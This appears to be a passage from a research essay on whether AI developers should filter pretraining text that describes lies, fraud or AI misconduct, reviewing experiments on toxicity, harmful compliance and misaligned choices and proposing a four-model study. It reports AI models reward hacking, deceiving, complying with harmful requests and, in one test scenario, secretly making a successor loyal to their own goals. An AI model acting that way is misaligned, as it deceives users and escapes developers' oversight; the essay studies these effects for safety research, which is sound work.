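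Other kinds of framing do seem to work. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) rewrote their training prompts to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour. To discourage reward hacking, for instance, they trained a model on prompts requesting code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. Across four settings, the models learned less of the bad behaviour than they did from the original prompts, and kept most of the intended skills. Slocum and colleagues found something similar for beliefs. When they trained a model on conversations whose opening instructions listed the false claims and told it to pretend they were true, it no longer believed them. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents helped only partly.

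These framings may work because they give the model a reason for the bad text that doesn't apply elsewhere. If a prompt asks for a cheating program, the model can learn to cheat on request without learning to cheat in general. Putting "The swindler wrote" before a quoted email might likewise keep the model from learning to deceive in general, by tying the words to the swindler, or it might have as little effect as "DO NOT USE". Neither Wichers and colleagues nor Slocum and colleagues used attributed quotations in these tests. A developer worried about imitation could mask the quoted email and still train the model on the explanation around it.

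## What would a model lose if these documents were filtered out?

A developer who worries about imitation could delete every document that repeats a known falsehood or describes a deception. This would prevent the model from copying the falsehoods and deceptions in fact-checks, reports of fraud trials and histories of bad medicine, but it would also prevent the model from learning anything from those documents.

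### What each kind of document teaches

| Documents | What they teach | What a model might do without them |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks | A claim together with the evidence against it | Treat an old myth as an open question |
| Trial records | How questioning and other evidence exposed a lie | Accept a story that the evidence contradicts |
| Reporting on fraud | How a fraud worked and what its warning signs were | Miss the same signs in a new fraud |
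| Histories of discredited theories | Why people believed the theory and what changed their minds | Read an old textbook as current science |
| Consultations and similar dialogue | How to correct someone who is mistaken | Lecture the person, or just agree |

The explanation in a fact-check can be more useful than the verdict. A good fact-check on vaccines and autism explains that parents often notice the first signs of autism at about the age when children get the MMR vaccine. A model trained only on statements that vaccines are safe could give the right answer, but it might not be able to explain the coincidence to a parent who has noticed it.

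Trial records are valuable because they contain both a lie and its exposure. A defendant says "I was at home all evening", the prosecutor produces a phone record, and the defendant changes the story. Most lies that succeed are never exposed, so the text that contains them gives a model no sign that anything is wrong.

Some of this material is replaceable. For example, immunology textbooks explain how vaccines work without mentioning autism. But most people who write about magnets and arthritis are either selling magnets or debunking them, and a model that had read neither group would have to guess whether magnets help.

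A crude filter could even leave the remaining text more one-sided than before, since keywords catch debunkers more reliably than believers.

### Four kinds of knowledge about deception

Suppose a fund manager sends a client ten years of accounts that show a gain of about 1% every month, in good markets and bad. A model helping the client could have any of four kinds of knowledge:

- It may know that people deceive, and so consider the possibility that the manager invented the figures.
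- It may recognise this deception, because real investments rarely produce such smooth gains.
- It may know the correction, if investigators have already shown that the fund is a fraud.
- It may be able to deceive, which here means that it could write convincing false accounts itself.

Filtering out these documents would probably do little to stop a model from learning that people lie or how to write a lie. Novels, jokes and proverbs show that people lie, and writing a lie takes little more than knowing the truth and guessing what the reader will believe. Models can also learn skills from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early model trained on English web pages, learned some basic French from phrases quoted on those pages.

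Corrections are easier to remove because many of them appear in only a few documents. They are also easy to restore, since a model with a search tool can look up a fact-check. The ability to recognize deception seems the most vulnerable, because it depends on having seen many lies next to whatever exposed them, and a search can't replace it when nobody has reported the fraud yet. If that is right, a filter that deleted every mention of deception would make a model worse at detecting lies but leave it about as able to lie as before.

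Nobody appears to have measured any of these losses for deception. The closest experiments are about toxic language, harmful requests and stories of AI misconduct, and they apply to deception only by analogy.

### Can a model recognise what it has never read?

The toxicity research began with Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023). In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text after removing different amounts of profanity, insults and threats. The most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying it, even after the researchers fine-tuned every model on that task. The models that identified toxic text best were trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages.

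In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abuse. The posts' share of the training tokens ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each step. As the share rose, the models became steadily better at telling toxic statements from harmless ones. A moderate share also improved their general knowledge.

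The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head, a small component of the model. With 25% 4chan text, the probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than with none, but more heads yielded highly accurate probes.

Li and colleagues explain this with a theory about crowding. A network has to represent more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

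entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is a vector of length one in the direction of concept i. A score of 0 means the concept is at right angles to all the others, and a score of 1 means it lies on the same line as one of them. In a toy network with 12 patterns to fit into four dimensions, patterns that were rare in training were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. If toxicity is similarly rare in a filtered corpus, its direction may overlap with that of a harmless concept, and suppressing toxicity would then damage that concept too.

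Li and colleagues tested this by steering, which pushes a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it generates text. The table shows the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100, and their prediction error on ordinary text.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity of output | Error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
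| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. But it was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering, and the weak steering damaged its predictions much less. The benefit shrank when the share of 4chan text went above 10%. It also depended on the treatment. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity was 27.5 with 10% 4chan text and 38.9 without it, but after ordinary fine-tuning the scores were almost the same, at 37.6 and 39.3.

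Li and colleagues studied only toxicity, but they suggest testing other features that developers filter for. Someone could repeat their experiment with lies, since researchers originally developed this kind of steering to make models more truthful.

People on 4chan mostly use abusive language in their own voices, so in this analogy their posts correspond to the campaigner's blog, not to the fact-check. If the result carried over to deception, it would be a reason to keep even some of the blogs. But it may not carry over, because an insult is usually recognizable from its wording, while a lie can look exactly like a true statement. A model may therefore learn little about lying from lies that nothing nearby exposes. The defendant's false alibi, for example, is more instructive when the phone record that contradicts it is included.

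Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.7 billion parameters on maths problems to see whether their safety training would survive, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. A model pretrained on unfiltered text complied 38.8% of the time, and one pretrained only on the safest text complied 43.8% of the time. Adding harmful pages that a language model had rewritten with explanations and context, which makes them closer to fact-checks, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Also adding documents in which someone refuses a harmful request or explains why it is wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

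The model trained only on safe text did worst, and adding text that discussed harmful subjects responsibly helped. However, the rewritten pages also added a large amount of new text in an educational style, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mentioning harmful material from the effect of training on more explanations.

### Deleting discussion of AI misconduct

The most relevant evidence on deleting mentions comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, which reports experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions an AI system could take, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the system's developers want. In one scenario, the system is designing its successor and can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals.

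The researchers filtered the corpus with a blocklist that removed general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist removed 9.30% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. It would also have caught safety researchers' warnings about deceptive AI, so much of what it removed probably described misconduct without recommending it.

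The researchers trained other models on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the text. One set of these documents showed AI systems misbehaving, and the other showed them behaving well, often after considering a misaligned action and rejecting it. The researchers wrote documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held out another 1,503 to test whether the effects would spread to them.

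The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices right after pretraining and again after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the second test, the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Matched scenarios, before | Held-out scenarios, before | Matched scenarios, after | Held-out scenarios, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
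| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misconduct added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misconduct added only near the end | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Filtered, good conduct added throughout | 4% | 4% | 7% | 6% |

The filter clearly helped, including on the held-out scenarios. This is the best evidence that deleting descriptions of misconduct can improve a model's conduct. But the filtered model may also have learned less. When asked to take personality tests as an AI system, it gave answers closer to random, probably because it had learned little about how such systems behave. That alone can't explain its choices in the scenarios, though, since guessing would have produced misaligned choices half the time.

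Adding good examples helped much more than filtering, and filtering made little further difference once a model had them. Like a fact-check, the good examples often mention the wrong option in order to reject it. They also closely resembled the test, with about 2,800 of them for each matched scenario. Replacing them with fiction about kindly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, gave much worse results.

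After post-training, the model that had read about misconduct throughout pretraining chose it less often than the unfiltered model, 21% of the time against 34%. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to target in post-training, which would fit the results with 4chan. But a model that met such documents only near the end of pretraining chose misconduct 42% of the time, so any benefit depends on when the exposure happens. Because of the cost, the researchers trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

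The effect, like that of the documents about a cheating Claude, may depend on the text being about AI systems, so deleting reports of human fraud may not produce the same improvement.

### The case for filtering anyway

The simplest argument for deleting these documents is that the model would have less to imitate. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* gives some evidence that descriptions of misconduct can change a model's behavior, and even a small number of actual examples can have a large effect. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, fell by 25% when misaligned examples made up just 1% of its fine-tuning data. Llama 3.1 8B was less sensitive, with its deception rate rising from 25.7% to 30.6% when 30% of the examples were misaligned.

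Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so each example has more influence. A swindler's email in a news report would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus and would come with a description of the harm it did. The result is a good reason to keep dishonest examples out of fine-tuning data, but a much weaker reason to remove court reports from the web text.

Filters for dangerous technical knowledge have a stronger record. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing a list of options. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by post-training.

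The filter's one clear weakness was that filtered models could use a passage containing the answer nearly as well as unfiltered ones when the researchers put it in the prompt. This is a problem for keeping hazardous biology away from a model, but it helps with corrections, because a model that has never read a particular fact-check could presumably still use one that a search tool finds.

Filtering works against hazardous biology but not reliably against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this is because filters can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents. It suggests they are less suited to propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive, which a model can show without specific knowledge.

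Deception involves both knowledge and propensity. Forging a particular laboratory's audit trail takes precise knowledge, and a developer could reasonably filter out instructions for it. A willingness to mislead a customer is a propensity, and the model needs no special documents to act on it. If the hypothesis is right, deleting news reports of fraud is unlikely to make a model honest.

A filtered model can still learn to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, those with medical text filtered out of their training data learned to do so better than an unfiltered model. But a question about a catheter is easy to recognise as medical, even for a model that can't answer it, whereas a false claim about a company's profits may look just like a true one. A model with little knowledge of fraud might therefore fail to identify what it should refuse.

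### Does more computing power make filtering unnecessary?

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, May 2026) offers a different reason to keep the documents. It compares training on unfiltered samples of Common Crawl with training on versions cleaned by standard quality filters. The five filters ranged from a simple check for common English words to a full pipeline that kept about 2% of the text. On a sample of 670 million tokens, small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough.

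Deliberately adding strings of random letters to the training data also did little harm to sufficiently large models. These models even learned something from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared close together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to handle bad text separately, so the bad text doesn't interfere with what the model learns from good text.

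They estimate that for the 240 trillion tokens in their full collection, not filtering would become the better choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they give as the best estimate for the largest training runs. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens. They also judged the models mainly on their predictions of other text and did no post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how unfiltered text affects an assistant's honesty.

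The most important limit on applying this result to deception is that the junk was easy to tell from good text. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size would learn the wrong capital of France if it read "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough, but they argue that such text is rare. For medical genetics exam questions, for example, they found an average of 2.80 matching documents per question that supported the correct answer and 0.23 that contradicted it.

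But the false medical claims that Jia and colleagues studied often have far more support on the web than wrong answers to genetics exam questions do. For claims like these, more computing power may only help a model learn the content of the documents more thoroughly.

Rathi and Radford's filters had a greater effect on larger models, which is compatible with Mohri and colleagues' finding despite seeming to contradict it. Rathi and Radford measured how badly filtered models did on the removed subject, whereas Mohri and colleagues measured performance on text in general. In both cases, larger models benefited more from the text that a filter would have deleted. If the same is true of fact-checks and trial records, deleting them will harm future models more than today's.

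### Training four models to find out

A developer could measure the loss directly by training four models that differ only in which documents about a set of false claims they read:

| Model | Documents that assert the claims | Documents that only mention them |
|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | Yes |
| Asserting only | Yes | No |
| Mentioning only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

The researchers should replace the documents they leave out with the same amount of other text on the same subjects, such as accurate pages about vaccines that never mention autism. Otherwise a model might do worse only because it was trained on less text about medicine. They would also need people to check the labels, since a labeler that confused fact-checks with endorsements would make the difference between the models less clear.

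The design shows whether mentions are useful and whether their usefulness depends on having read the assertions too. If each name stands for that model's score on some test, the average effect of the mentioning documents is

½ × [(all − asserting only) + (mentioning only − neither)]

and the interaction is

(all − asserting only) − (mentioning only − neither)

Suppose the four models, in the order of the table, correctly identify 80%, 70%, 72% and 68% of lies. The mentioning documents then add 10 points when the training data also includes the assertions and 4 points when it doesn't. These gains average 7 points and differ by 6 (the interaction), which would suggest that refutations help a model more when it has also been trained on the claims they refute.

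The tests should measure the four kinds of knowledge separately. To test knowledge of corrections, researchers could ask about the false claims directly and also set tasks that depend on those claims, since direct questions can miss what a model has learned. To test recognition, they would need new lies mixed with true statements in the same style. For example, a model might get an email saying that a plant is down for repairs and a maintenance log showing that the plant is running normally. In half the cases, the log would confirm the email, so a model that treated every email as false wouldn't score well.

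Multiple-choice tests need particular care. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a four-option biology test, where random guessing would score 25%. Similarly, a model could appear to spot lies by picking out longer sentences, if the test's false statements were written at greater length than its true ones.

Honesty is harder to test, because a model that knows fewer facts will make more false statements by mistake. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detecting deception from models' internal activity, drew out falsehoods in several ways without simply telling a model to lie. Models played social deception games against themselves, were pressured to abandon a correct answer, or continued a conversation as a persona. A judge then marked each statement as truthful, untruthful, ambiguous or unverifiable. The researchers in the four-way experiment could use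 similar situations, but should first check that each model knows the true answer. They could also ask the models to write convincing lies in a separate test, to find out whether those that lie less are more honest or just less skilled at lying.

The timing of the documents could change the result. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about misconduct near the end of pretraining had a much larger effect than spreading them throughout. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found the safest results when the interventions started at the beginning, at least when a search procedure steered the model's answers. Spreading the documents throughout would be more realistic, because that is how they appear in web text. Researchers should also repeat every test after post-training, because post-training reversed the apparent effect of the misconduct documents in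 *Alignment Pretraining*.

According to that study, each 6.9-billion-parameter model cost about $35,000, so training each of the four models three times to measure chance variation would cost about $420,000. A cheaper option is to divide several hundred false claims at random into four groups, give each group a different treatment, and train one model on all of them. This would show what a model learns from the documents about particular claims, but not whether reading about deception in general makes it better at spotting deception, because the same model would have read all four groups.

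If the toxicity results carry over, the asserting-only model should spot lies better than the model that read neither kind of document and be easier to make honest afterwards. If the benefit comes from seeing lies exposed, the mentioning-only model should do better still. It might also lie more often than the model that read neither, which would mean that descriptions of deception teach a model to imitate it to some extent as well as recognize it.

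Finally, researchers could give all four models a search tool that covers fact-checks, court records and fraud reports. If the model trained on neither kind of document then caught up with the others on both corrections and new lies, developers could filter much more freely, as long as their models always had access to search. If it caught up only on corrections, developers would have a good reason to keep the trials and fraud reports in the pretraining corpus.
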